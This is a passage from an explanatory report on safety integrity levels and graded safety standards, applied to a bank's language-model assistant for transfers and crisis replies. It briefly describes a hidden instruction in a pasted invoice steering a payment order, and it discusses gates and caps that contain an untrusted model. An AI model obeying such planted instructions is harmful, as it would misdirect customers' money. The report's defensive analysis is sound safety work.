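IEC 61508 deals with hazardous events one at a time, and Ladkin argues that this can hide the total risk. He uses an example from the engineer Derek Fowler, in which air traffic control consists of about 100 independent subsystems. If each has 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, the lowest rate that can be claimed under SIL 4, the whole system has about 10⁻⁷, which is at least ten times the typical target of 10⁻⁸ or lower. Rule B avoids this problem because it starts from a total and divides it.

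Treating hazards separately can also make a system more dangerous. In the 1980s, American researchers tested an ignition-resistant jet fuel by crash-landing a remote-controlled Boeing 720 on steel blades that cut open its tanks. The fuel burned less fiercely than ordinary fuel but would have required new fuel systems, which might have made engines fail in flight. Engineers who followed IEC 61508 literally could remove the fire hazard and then reduce the engine hazard to its own tolerable level, but the combined risk might still be higher than before.

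### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has its own scale of automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Engineers rate each hazard on severity (how bad the injury could be), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm). A hazard gets ASIL D only if it has the worst rating on all three. One step down on any of them gives ASIL C, and further steps lead to B, then A, then ordinary quality management with no ASIL.

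*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), a collection of safety limits from many industries, gives headlights as an example of ASIL B, cruise control as an example of ASIL C, and the brakes on all wheels as an example of ASIL D. The target for random hardware failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour for B and C, and 10⁻⁸ per hour for D.

Controllability would be a useful addition to the bank's rules. A customer who has to confirm a transfer can spot the wrong name and stop the payment, but a suicidal customer who gets a bad reply is poorly placed to recognise and correct it.

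Aviation safety requirements depend on how a failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. Under AC 25.1309, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a failure condition that would normally destroy the aircraft must have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Zamalloa-Chion gives ranges of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which may kill a small number of passengers, and 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ for major ones, which may injure people or add significantly to the crew's workload.

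The limit of 10⁻⁹ comes from a budget much like Rule B. Historically, about one serious accident occurred per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all systems together one such accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

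A companion standard, DO-178C, grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

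IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, sorts software into three classes by the harm it could contribute to. Class C covers death or serious injury, class B covers lesser injury, and class A covers no injury. In an infusion pump, the software that sets the dose might be in class C and the software that prints a usage report in class A. Developers must assume that the software will fail when they classify it, so they can't lower its class by arguing that a failure is unlikely. They can lower it by adding protection outside the software.

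| Standard | Basis for the level | Levels, strictest first | Numerical limit at the strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Risk reduction needed | SIL 4 to SIL 1 | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10⁻⁴ per demand |
| ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability | ASIL D to ASIL A | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures |
| AC 25.1309 with DO-178C | Severity of the failure's effect | Software levels A to E | Below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure condition |
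| IEC 62304 | Severity of the possible injury | Classes C to A | None |

In all these industries, one product can contain functions at different levels, as long as a fault in a less critical function cannot interfere with a more critical one.

### Random faults and design faults

The failure rates in the SIL tables apply to random hardware failures, as the software company itemis notes in its glossary. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick or a particular chip will burn out, but engineers can run thousands of identical parts, count the failures and calculate a rate.

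Software does not wear out. Any mistake in it is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Engineers call these failures systematic. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of two parts of a program that wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Only a change to the design can remove this fault, so replacing the computer would not help.

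A design can cause a failure, as it did when an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in September 1993. The A320 used digital logic to keep its ground spoilers and reverse thrust from operating in flight, and one condition for releasing them was that the aircraft's weight was on its wheels. The aircraft landed fast on a very wet runway, and the spoilers and reverse thrust did not work for about 9 seconds, nor the wheel brakes for 13. It ran off the runway and two people died. The same logic would have delayed the braking of any other A320 that landed the same way.

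Even for hardware, a calculated rate covers only the failures that engineers know about. On the Boeing 767, a hydraulic interlock was designed to prevent reverse thrust in flight, and nobody knew of a way it could fail. In May 1991, a Lauda Air 767 crashed in Thailand after a thrust reverser deployed in the air. Tests then showed that ageing rubber seals could shed particles that jammed a valve in the interlock.

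For software, a SIL works as a list of methods. IEC 61508 classes techniques as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended at each level. These include formal methods, which use mathematics to specify a program or prove things about it. A SIL 3 certificate shows that the software's developers followed the methods for that level, but they may not have measured whether it has fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour.

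### Do the methods deliver the rates?

Ladkin writes that no study has ever linked a specific development technique to a specific quality of software, let alone a whole set of techniques to the four safety integrity levels (SILs). Even if a technique did reduce failures, there would be no reason to expect the resulting failure rate to fall exactly on one of the powers of ten that divide the levels. He reports that many thoughtful engineers consider the standard's requirements on SILs "irrecoverably flawed".

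His figures on programming errors show how large the gap is. When he wrote, typical safety-critical code had about one error per 1,000 lines, and the best developers, who used formal methods throughout, had about one per 25,000. A program of 100,000 lines would contain about 100 errors at the typical rate and about 4 at the best rate. Engineers can rarely say in advance what an error will do, so it is safest to assume that any error could cause a dangerous failure. Even four such errors are hard to reconcile with a claim to meet SIL 3, which requires less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

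Ladkin would prefer to let developers choose their own methods but require them to provide good evidence about the finished software. He admits, however, that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate failure rates below about 10⁻⁵ an hour, where SIL 1 begins. The critics therefore have no ready replacement for prescribed methods at the stricter levels.

That limit on testing is also the best argument for the methods. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence, and conclude that engineers must thoroughly understand a system's internal design and operation. Careful specification and proof help engineers gain that understanding, even if nobody can convert it into a failure rate.

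Defenders can also reply that a level was never meant to be a measured failure rate. Under DO-178C, engineers may not derive a failure rate from a software level. According to the IEC (2026), the next edition of IEC 61508 will distinguish more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the "systematic capability" its developers have achieved. Systematic capability is the degree of confidence that design faults will not prevent a component from meeting a given SIL. The distinction answers the charge that the standard confuses methods with rates, but it does not establish how much confidence a given set of methods deserves.

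The safety record gives the methods some support. Zamalloa-Chion argues that failures almost never happen under most of these standards, and that those that do probably involve products that did not follow the standard, though he adds that the cause is hard to establish. Airliners also have duplicated equipment, trained pilots and investigators who study each accident, so we cannot tell from their safety record how much the software methods contribute. Ladkin thinks that formal methods can cut errors by a factor of ten to a hundred. Level A software probably has fewer faults than level C software, but nobody knows how many fewer, so the evidence supports the ranking of the levels better than the numbers attached to them.

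Following IEC 61508 has a legal benefit in Britain whether or not it reduces failures, because the Health and Safety Executive often uses the standard to judge whether a company has made a risk as low as reasonably practicable. The safety engineer Felix Redmill has pointed out that the law could require more than the SIL does, because developers fix the SIL early and may later find a cheap way to reduce the risk further.

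### Does AI need a SIL?

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Sovrano and Masetti interpret this as a practical ban and attribute it to concerns that AI makes software harder to understand, predict and test. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the entry more narrowly. The entry appears under fault correction, next to one on systems that reconfigure themselves while running. In their view, it concerns AI that reacts to faults in a control system and does not settle whether AI may be part of the system's normal design.

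Braband (Siemens Mobility) and Schäbe (TÜV Rheinland) argue that AI needs a SIL if it performs a safety task. Engineers treat a control system as a black box when they determine its SIL, so the same hazard analysis works whether the system runs a conventional program or a trained model. The result depends on what happens after an error. A robot that gives patients medicine would need a SIL, but an assistance system normally would not if a person can always override it.

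Their main proposal is to treat a model's errors like random hardware failures and give the model part of the failure budget. A SIL 1 function that operates continuously must have fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. If the hardware accounts for 4 × 10⁻⁶, for example, the model has to stay below 6 × 10⁻⁶. Normally, software gets no share of the budget because its faults are systematic rather than random.

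To show how one might calculate a model's share, Braband and Schäbe describe a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. They assume the measurements in each group follow a normal distribution, so the error rates depend only on the two averages, the two spreads and the cut-off. If the cut-off is four standard deviations from each average, the classifier gets about 1 object in 32,000 wrong. But this figure depends on the extreme ends of the distributions, where a sample of a few hundred objects would contain no data. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes the true distributions are known.

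A chat assistant is much further from that ideal because nobody can write down the distribution of everything customers might say. The alternative is to rely on experience in use, for which Braband and Schäbe give minimums of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. One system would need about 340 years to reach the lower figure, and they acknowledge that such totals are hard to accumulate.

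*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) combines the SIL a function would otherwise have with a rating of the task's complexity, which depends on how varied the inputs are and how open-ended the output is. The result, called an "AI-SIL", indicates how rigorous the development and checking should be. Customers can ask for a transfer in many ways, but the output is a payment order with a few fields. In a crisis conversation, both the message and the reply are open-ended, so the crisis path would need more rigorous work even if its failures were no more harmful. The AI-SIL does not show that the extra work achieves any particular failure rate.

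Khlaaf doubts that the existing approach can transfer to AI without new techniques. Engineers can't yet quantify a model's failures as they can those of control equipment, which makes it hard to determine the tolerable risk for a particular hazard. Many methods that build confidence in ordinary software also don't work on trained models. A developer can check the code that trains a model, but that code doesn't determine what the model learns.

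She recommends starting with the conditions a system is designed for, which makers of self-driving cars call its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. A general-purpose model would need a separate risk assessment for each intended use, just as aviation authorities approve particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. This supports setting limits by type of action. The approach suits transfers better than crisis conversations, because the bank can restrict the amounts, currencies and payees of transfers, while a crisis conversation can begin in the middle of a question about a card fee.

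Interest in graded levels has since spread to agents. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks. It found the same gaps in all four fields, including a lack of standard tests and too little monitoring while agents run. It calls for a shared framework similar to the graded certification in aviation and the car industry.

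### The standards in late 2026

Standards bodies have begun to address AI, but the new rules are unfinished. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives guidance on AI in safety functions without setting requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can show that class I technology complies with existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully comply, but engineers can identify extra measures that would reduce the risk enough. For class III, they know of no sufficient measures. The report also classifies uses of AI, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no possible effect on one.

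The report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces, also warns about models that keep learning in use. Their behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested, which undermines the evidence that they are safe. The bank would face a similar problem whenever its supplier replaced the model.

The draft scope of IEC 61508's third edition covers class I, and class II if developers also meet ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to the technical report. It does not cover class III software, although the hardware that runs it can still have a SIL. A large language model that writes free-form replies would probably belong in class III today, so the bank could get its servers certified but not the model.

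Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, but the IEC had not yet published it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and the 2010 edition remains current until then. The third part of TS 22440, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The car industry already has separate guidance, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which includes a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI.

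DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says the planned requirements in TS 22440 also cover conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system's errors. The bank could use such a function for transfers. A fixed rule that blocks large payments to new payees is ordinary software, so engineers can specify and test it without certifying the model. On the crisis path, a fixed rule could keep a helpline number on the screen at all times, but it could not judge whether the model's reply was good.

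## Can one model hold several safety levels?

A car can have a strict safety level for its brakes and none for its music player, because a software failure in the music player cannot affect the brakes. The bank's assistant has no such separation, because one model writes the answers about fees, the payment orders and the replies to people in crisis. If the bank literally followed the engineering rule for software that mixes levels in this way, it would have to hold the whole model to the safety level of its most dangerous job.

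### The highest-level rule

Clause 7.4.2.9 of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, covers programs that carry out safety functions with different SILs. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, states the rule as "all of the software shall be treated as belonging to the highest SIL". The rule does not apply if the design shows adequate independence between the functions and the developers document their reasons. Similarly, if a program mixes safety functions with ordinary ones, all of its software counts as safety-related unless the developers can show that the ordinary functions cannot harm the safety functions.

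Independence covers both memory and time, so one function must not change another's data or use up processor time that the other needs. According to the guide, developers who cannot show complete independence may instead show that they control any violation of it. *AXI-REALM* (2025), a paper on regulating data traffic inside computer chips, interprets the clause more strictly, as requiring both complete independence and control of violations. The difference matters for a language model because the bank may be able to catch a violation but is unlikely to be able to rule one out.

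ISO 26262 has the same default for cars. Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, explain that a chip or program with several functions inherits the ASIL of the most critical one. Developers can avoid this by showing freedom from interference, meaning that no fault can spread from a less critical element to a more critical one and cause danger. The safety consultancy exida distinguishes this from full independence, which also rules out common-cause failures, where one fault makes two elements fail at once. Two programs that never access each other's memory may be free from interference, but they are not independent if both stop when the same power supply fails.

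ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry, describes two designs that carmakers can choose between to comply. In a "maximum ASIL" design, developers build everything to the highest level. In a "mixed ASIL" design, they build each part to its own level and keep the parts separate. Separation suits products in which only a few functions are safety-related, though it adds complexity and can slow the software down. Without it, the whole program is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. The mechanism that separates the parts must meet the highest level.

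In aviation, the separation is called partitioning. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) quotes the relevant section of DO-178C. A partitioned component should not contaminate another's code, data or inputs and outputs, and should use the shared processor only during its scheduled time. A failure in hardware that only one component uses should not harm the other components.

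### How engineers separate functions on one computer

Engineers separate memory with a circuit in the processor that checks every read and write. The circuit blocks each program from addresses outside its own range. Each program also gets a fixed quota of memory, so a faulty one cannot use up the memory the others need.

The processor's time is divided in a similar way. The processor follows a fixed cycle, for example 10 milliseconds for the brakes and then 10 for the display. If the display program gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes only its own 10 milliseconds. A small program called a hypervisor usually enforces both kinds of separation. Cinque, Cotroneo and colleagues note in *Virtualizing Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2021) that critical products often use fixed-allocation hypervisors, which are smaller and therefore easier to test and certify.

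This is necessary in robots, for example, because motor control has to run on time, but standard robot software often runs it in shared memory with the user interface, which can wait. The robot project in *Jiao* (2026) isolated a control loop meant to run 1,000 times a second, and the loop's timing became much more regular. Programs can also delay each other when they share the connections inside a chip. *AXI-REALM* added a circuit that regulates this traffic and cut a critical component's wait for access from 266 clock cycles to 11.

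Fixed time slots waste capacity, because engineers have to reserve enough time for the slowest run they consider possible. In 2007, Steve Vestal proposed giving each task several estimates of its longest running time, each with a different degree of confidence. Suppose a brake task and a display task share a processor that repeats its work every 20 milliseconds. In tests the brake task has never taken more than 5 milliseconds, but the certifier accepts only a cautious figure of 12. The display task needs 10. With the cautious figure, the two tasks need 22 milliseconds and do not fit. Under Vestal's approach, engineers use the 12 only to check that the brake task meets its deadline, which it does if it runs first. They use the 5 to check the display task, and both tasks pass. If the brake task needs more than 5 milliseconds, the display task may have to wait.

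Later research on these "mixed-criticality" systems is mostly about what should happen at that moment. *Resource Efficient Isolation Mechanisms in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (2020) notes that many studies make pessimistic assumptions as soon as a single critical task overruns, and that most ignore the boundaries between components from different suppliers. It adds an estimate of how many critical tasks will overrun at once, so that an overrun in one component doesn't have to interrupt the others.

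The bank could use the same idea when computing power or staff is short. In a busy hour, it could delay answers about card deliveries so that people in crisis still get a quick reply. But scheduling only determines which task uses the processor and when, and the paths of a language model share much more than a processor.

### Shared weights and shared context

A language model computes each word from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its context, the text it is currently working from. The bank cannot identify one block of weights for transfers and another for crisis replies. If the supplier trains the model to be brisker about fees, its replies to a customer in crisis may become brisker too. Developers of conventional software can show that changing one module left the rest of the code identical. Because the bank has no such evidence for a new version of the model, it would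 have to retest every path after each update.

The paths also share context. Suppose a customer pastes in an invoice and asks about one of the charges. The invoice is still in the context when she asks for a transfer a minute later, so an account number or a hidden instruction in it can affect the payment order. Aircraft memory protection does not address this problem. Cesarano and colleagues point out that DO-178C requires at least that components be blocked from writing to each other's memory, but its rule against contamination does not stop one component from reading another's memory. In a language model, reading alone can cause interference, because anything the model reads can change what it writes.

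The strongest argument for one strict limit is that the paths of a single model are not independent, so they do not qualify for the exception, and the whole model should have the same safety level as its crisis path.

However, the rule does not require a wrong opening time to be as rare as a failed crisis reply, because a SIL for software specifies how rigorously to develop it. ZVEI explains that in a maximum ASIL design, functions unrelated to safety get one additional safety requirement, which is not to interfere with the other functions. The bank could therefore still tolerate 0.5% wrong answers under Rule B. Holding answers to the crisis limit of 1 in 10,000 would prevent 49,000 bad answers a year, worth €98,000, but it would cost about €390,000, at €230,000 for each tenfold cut in the error rate.

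The rule does affect how much evidence the bank needs about the shared model, because the bank would have to show, as rigorously as the crisis path requires, that nothing on the other paths makes crisis replies worse. Nobody knows how to show this for a large language model. ZVEI also warns that third-party software is hard to include in a maximum ASIL design, because the buyer often does not know how the supplier developed it and cannot influence that development. A bank that rents its model from an AI company has the same problem.

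The bank could build its own partitions by starting a fresh context for each transfer and passing on only the payee and the amount. This would keep the pasted invoice out of the context where the payment is ordered. But if a customer sends all her savings to her sister and adds that she won't be needing the money, the fresh context would also leave out that remark, which may be the only warning the bank gets.

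The bank could also use a separate model for each path, but then something has to sort the conversations. All the paths would share this sorter, so by ZVEI's reasoning it would have to meet the highest safety level. If it missed 1% of the 10,000 crisis conversations a year, 100 people would get replies from a model meant for questions about fees, while Rule B allows one failure a year on the whole crisis path. Models that pass work to each other are not isolated either. Al-Refai and colleagues note that small errors in one agent's output can spread through the others.

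### Moving the strict requirement to a gate

The usual solution is to set a lower safety requirement for the model. The bank treats the model as untrusted software at a low safety level and puts the strict requirement on a separate gate that every transfer has to pass. According to The 61508 Association, IEC 61508 allows developers to combine an element that falls short of the required SIL with other elements, provided the combination meets it.

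The bank can use several gates for transfers. A spending cap could block any transfer above €500, along with any that would take the day's total above €1,000. Without the daily total, a faulty agent could send €499 repeatedly. The bank could also restrict the agent's credentials so that its payment system account can pay only people on the customer's saved list. Fixed rules can block duplicates or delay the first payment to a new payee. A second approver, such as the customer, an employee or another model, can review the order before the money moves. The payment system has to enforce these limits itself, because an instruction in the model's context never to send more than €500 can't guarantee that it won't.

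ISO 26262 allows engineers to replace one requirement with two, each of which achieves the safety goal by itself, and assign them to independent elements. The standard calls this ASIL decomposition. The rules are in part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which also covers coexisting elements and dependent failures. ASIL D can be split into C and A, into B and B, or into D and ordinary quality management. If the two elements are not independent enough, both requirements keep the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

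Favaro and Piovesan give the example of a motor in a car that must not start by mistake. The function is rated ASIL D, but an unwanted start is dangerous only above a certain speed, so the engineers add a check that blocks the motor above that speed. They first run the check on the main processor, but this does not lower the level required of the other software, because the two share an operating system and memory. The engineers then move the check to a simple programmable chip with its own clock and power supply, which costs about a tenth as much as a full processor. The chip must meet ASIL D, and the application software on the main processor needs only ordinary quality management.

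The speed sensor that feeds the chip also has to meet ASIL D. The bank's gate likewise needs facts that do not come from the model. If the model wrongly labels a payee as the customer's landlord and the gate relies on that label, the gate will not catch the error. The gate should look up the account number in the bank's own records instead.

Favaro and Piovesan also consider two full processors that do the same job at ASIL B. They reject this as too expensive, because a full processor costs much more than a simple part and developers would have to write the software in two different ways. Adding a second language model costs little by comparison. But the two models would count as independent only if they made different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may make the same ones.

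### When the model and the gate fail together

Suppose the model proposes a wrong transfer 1% of the time, which is worse than in the earlier example, and the gate misses 2% of wrong transfers. If the gate is equally likely to miss every kind of error, the failure rate is

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

The model would get 5,000 of the year's 500,000 transfers wrong and 100 of those would go through, which is exactly what Rule B allows.

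Now suppose that the gate always misses 10% of the model's errors. For example, a customer has two saved payees called Sarah and the model picks the wrong one. The payee is on the list and the amount is below the cap, so the order satisfies every fixed rule. If the gate still misses 2% of the other errors, the failure rate is

0.01 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.00118, or about 1 in 850

The bank would then have 590 wrong transfers a year, nearly six times its limit. The gate could never have caught 500 of them.

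In general, if p is the model's error rate, m the gate's miss rate for ordinary errors and β the share of errors that the gate always misses, the failure rate is

p × (β + (1 − β) × m)

Engineers use a similar β factor for equipment with duplicated parts. It is the share of failures that affect all the duplicates at once. The contents list of a 1997 draft of IEC 61508 includes tables for estimating it (IEC, 1997). The IEC says the forthcoming edition will add requirements on these common-cause failures to the part of the standard on hardware and systems.

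Once β is 10%, making the gate better at catching ordinary errors helps little. If the bank cut m from 2% to 0.2%, wrong transfers would fall only from 590 a year to 509. Halving the model's error rate would bring them down to 295, if β stayed the same. A second gate would do more if it caught the errors the first one always misses. For example, the app could show the customer the payee's full name and the date of the last payment to that person. If this caught nine in ten of the remaining errors of every kind, wrong transfers would fall to 59 a year.

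The bank could easily overlook the problem in testing. If its testers invent errors, such as random account numbers, they may find that the gate misses 2% of them and conclude that the transfer path meets its limit. But the gate misses 11.8% of the errors the model actually makes, so the bank has to test the gate on those.

Some overlap is likely because a model's errors tend to come in clusters. Braband and Schäbe point out that a trained classifier that gets one case wrong may get a whole set of similar cases wrong too. If the gate cannot detect one error in such a cluster, it will probably miss the others. β is likely to be especially high when the second approver is a copy of the same model, perhaps with the same misleading invoice in its context. Conventional engineering has had the same problem. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its main and backup guidance units, which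 ran the same software, failed for the same reason within a tenth of a second of each other.

Khlaaf objects more fundamentally that techniques designed for random hardware failures are unsuitable for AI, whose failures are systematic. On that view, the 1% and 2% are averages over last year's transfers, not fixed properties of the model and the gate, and a new invoice format that confuses both could suddenly change them. The calculation still shows how much the result depends on the overlap, but it is weak evidence that a path meets its limit.

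### Why a gate does not solve the crisis path

Gates suit transfers because a payment order is only a proposal until the payment system carries it out. The system can hold the order, check a few fields and refuse it. A reply to a customer in crisis is itself the action, and its quality depends on what she has said and how she will take the answer. A fixed rule can check that the reply includes a helpline number and avoids every banned word, but a reply that passes can still leave her feeling dismissed.

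ASIL decomposition also requires both elements to lead to the same safe state. For the motor, that state is off, and for a transfer, the money stays in the account, although a delay can also do harm. Blocking a crisis reply is also a failure, because it leaves the customer without an answer. In that case, the closest thing to a safe state is a trained person who answers at once, which the bank can provide only if enough staff are on duty.

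A gate on the crisis path also does nothing if the agent doesn't recognise the crisis. The agent then writes an ordinary answer about a card fee, which never reaches the gate. To catch such cases, the gate would also have to check all 10,000,000 ordinary answers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise 100,000 false alarms a year, ten for every real crisis conversation.

The bank could use a second language model as the gate that judges the first one's replies, but errors shared by the two models would matter even more here than for transfers. In the earlier example, the first model alone would fail in 100 crisis conversations a year, and the gate could miss only one of those failures. If 10% of the failures involve hints too indirect for either model to detect, ten people a year would get a failed response however well the gate handles the other cases. The share of failures that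 both models miss would have to be 1% or less, and the bank could hardly measure a rate that low with only about 100 failures a year.

On this path, therefore, either the language models or the bank's staff must meet the strict requirement. Even if the agent were barred from crisis conversations, it would still need a reliable model to recognise a crisis before handing the customer over.

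## Rules that already set limits by type of action

Since September 2019, European payment law has set different numerical limits on fraud for different payments. These limits cover the kind of transfer the bank's agent makes, although they were not written for AI. The rules and proposals written for agents are newer and much less precise.

### Fraud limits in European payments

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) normally requires a payment provider to use strong customer authentication to confirm who is ordering an online payment. The customer needs at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Authentication produces a code that works for only one amount and one payee, and the provider has to show the customer both.

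The bank's agent would face this check too. If the model changed the payee after the customer approved the order, the code would no longer work. But if the model picked the wrong Sarah before asking for approval, the code would match the wrong order, and only the customer could stop the payment.

Authentication slows payments down, so the regulation contains several exemptions. The one for "transaction risk analysis" has three conditions. The provider's fraud rate has to be low enough, the payment has to be within a ceiling, and a real-time check has to find no warning sign, such as unusual spending, malware or a payee in a high-risk location. The permitted fraud rate falls as the ceiling rises. These are the figures in the text as consolidated in September 2023:

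| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The bank's agent makes credit transfers, which move money directly from one account to another. This exemption never applies above €500, however low the provider's fraud rate is.

The exemption combines a release limit with a run-time limit. The provider measures its fraud rate over many payments, as the bank would when checking failures against a tolerable rate. The real-time check works like a run-time threshold because it can still require authentication for a single suspicious €20 payment.

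The European Banking Authority's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)* says that a provider calculates one fraud rate for all its remote card payments and one for all its remote credit transfers, not a separate rate for each payment size in the table. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.10% can skip authentication only for card payments up to €100, even if all the fraud was in larger payments. To skip it for larger card payments, the provider needs a lower overall card fraud rate. The bank could similarly let its agent make transfers of up to €100 without asking, and raise the ceiling as the agent's overall record improved.

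Multiplying each rate by its ceiling gives the fraud loss the rule allows on a payment of that size. For credit transfers, this is €0.015 at €100 and €0.025 at both €250 and €500. These limits are close to Rule A, which allows the same expected loss on every use. The amounts are also close to Rule A's €0.02, but only by coincidence, because that figure is invented. The card limits don't fit Rule A, because they allow a loss of €0.13 at €100, €0.15 at €250 and €0.05 at €500.

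To calculate its fraud rate, the provider divides the total value of unauthorised or fraudulent payments over 90 days, whether or not it recovered the money, by the total value of all payments of the same type. A €500 fraud therefore counts ten times as much as a €50 one, so the rate takes severity into account. But large, safe payments lower the rate, which allows more fraud elsewhere. A provider with €100 million of transfers in a quarter can have €5,000 of fraud and stay within the strictest limit. If a corporate client then moves another €100 million without any fraud, the provider can have €10,000 of fraud among its other customers and still meet that limit.

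Rule B's transfer limit of 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%, is looser than any of the credit-transfer limits, and Rule A's 0.002% is stricter than all of them. The comparison is rough because the bank counts transfers rather than euros, and because it counts mistakes that the European fraud rate probably leaves out. For example, if a customer approves a payment to the wrong Sarah, it is probably neither fraudulent nor unauthorised. The bank would have to keep its own count of such errors.

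A provider that uses the exemption must have its method and fraud rates audited every year, by an external auditor in the first year and at least every three years after that. If its fraud rate goes over a limit, the provider must tell its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters over the limit, it loses the exemption for payments in that range until it has a quarter within the limit again. It can still make those payments, but it must authenticate them unless another exemption applies.

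A quarterly measure is too slow to catch a faulty update that misdirects 100 payments in an afternoon. The bank would need a way to detect the fault and stop the agent the same day.

### Splitting payments to avoid the limit

A limit that depends on the amount gives people a reason to split large payments. The regulation limits this in a separate exemption for remote payments of up to €30. A provider can use the exemption only while the customer's earlier payments since the last authentication add up to no more than €100. If someone splits a €300 payment into ten payments of €30, the first four can go through without authentication, because the payments before the fourth total only €90. The payments before the fifth total €120, so the customer has to authenticate. Providers may count payments instead, with a limit of five earlier ones. Contactless card payments have a similar rule, with limits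 of €50 per payment and €150 in total.

The exemption for transaction risk analysis has no running total, so someone could split a €2,000 card payment into four payments of €500, each within the ceiling. The real-time check might flag the unusual pattern. Splitting also would not lower the provider's fraud rate, because four fraudulent payments of €500 add as much to it as one of €2,000. If the bank counted failures by number and by value, it would have similar protection against an agent that divided its work into smaller pieces.

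Some exemptions depend on the payee. If a customer puts a payee on a trusted list, the provider can skip authentication for payments to that payee, with no fixed ceiling on the amount. Adding someone to the list always requires authentication, because a fraudster who got onto it could receive many payments without a further check. The bank should apply the same logic to its agent. Although adding a payee moves no money, its limit should be at least as strict as the one for the largest transfer it makes possible.

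The regulation also exempts transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank. It therefore sets limits by both type of action (card or transfer) and context (amount, payee and recent history), so the two approaches are compatible.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

The most detailed proposal for agents is *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026 by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues. The draft proposes a standard document that a bank would issue for each agent it uses. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks in the United States, and now works with the non-profit MLCommons.

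Each profile specifies a level of autonomy, a setting, classes of action and controls, and contains one falsifiable claim, that the agent works reliably under those conditions. The claim applies to one installation rather than to a model or product, because the same product is far more dangerous with live payment credentials than in a test environment where it can only read data.

Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes:

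| Class | Example | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Calculate a score | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write an email for review | Fully |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest how to settle a case | Fully |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Yes |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
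| A8 Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Send a payment | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it increases other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | It increases the agent's reach |

The order reflects consequences as well as reversibility. Blocking a card ranks above notifying a customer, although it is easier to undo.

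The classes separate the bank's transfers from its answers, but not its answers from its crisis replies. Answers and crisis replies are both messages to a customer, so both would probably be in A7. They would have to be distinguished by setting, or operational design domain, which covers the use case, customers, data, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. The 52 candidate use cases include customer service chat and debt collection but not crisis conversations, though the list is open and the bank could add them.

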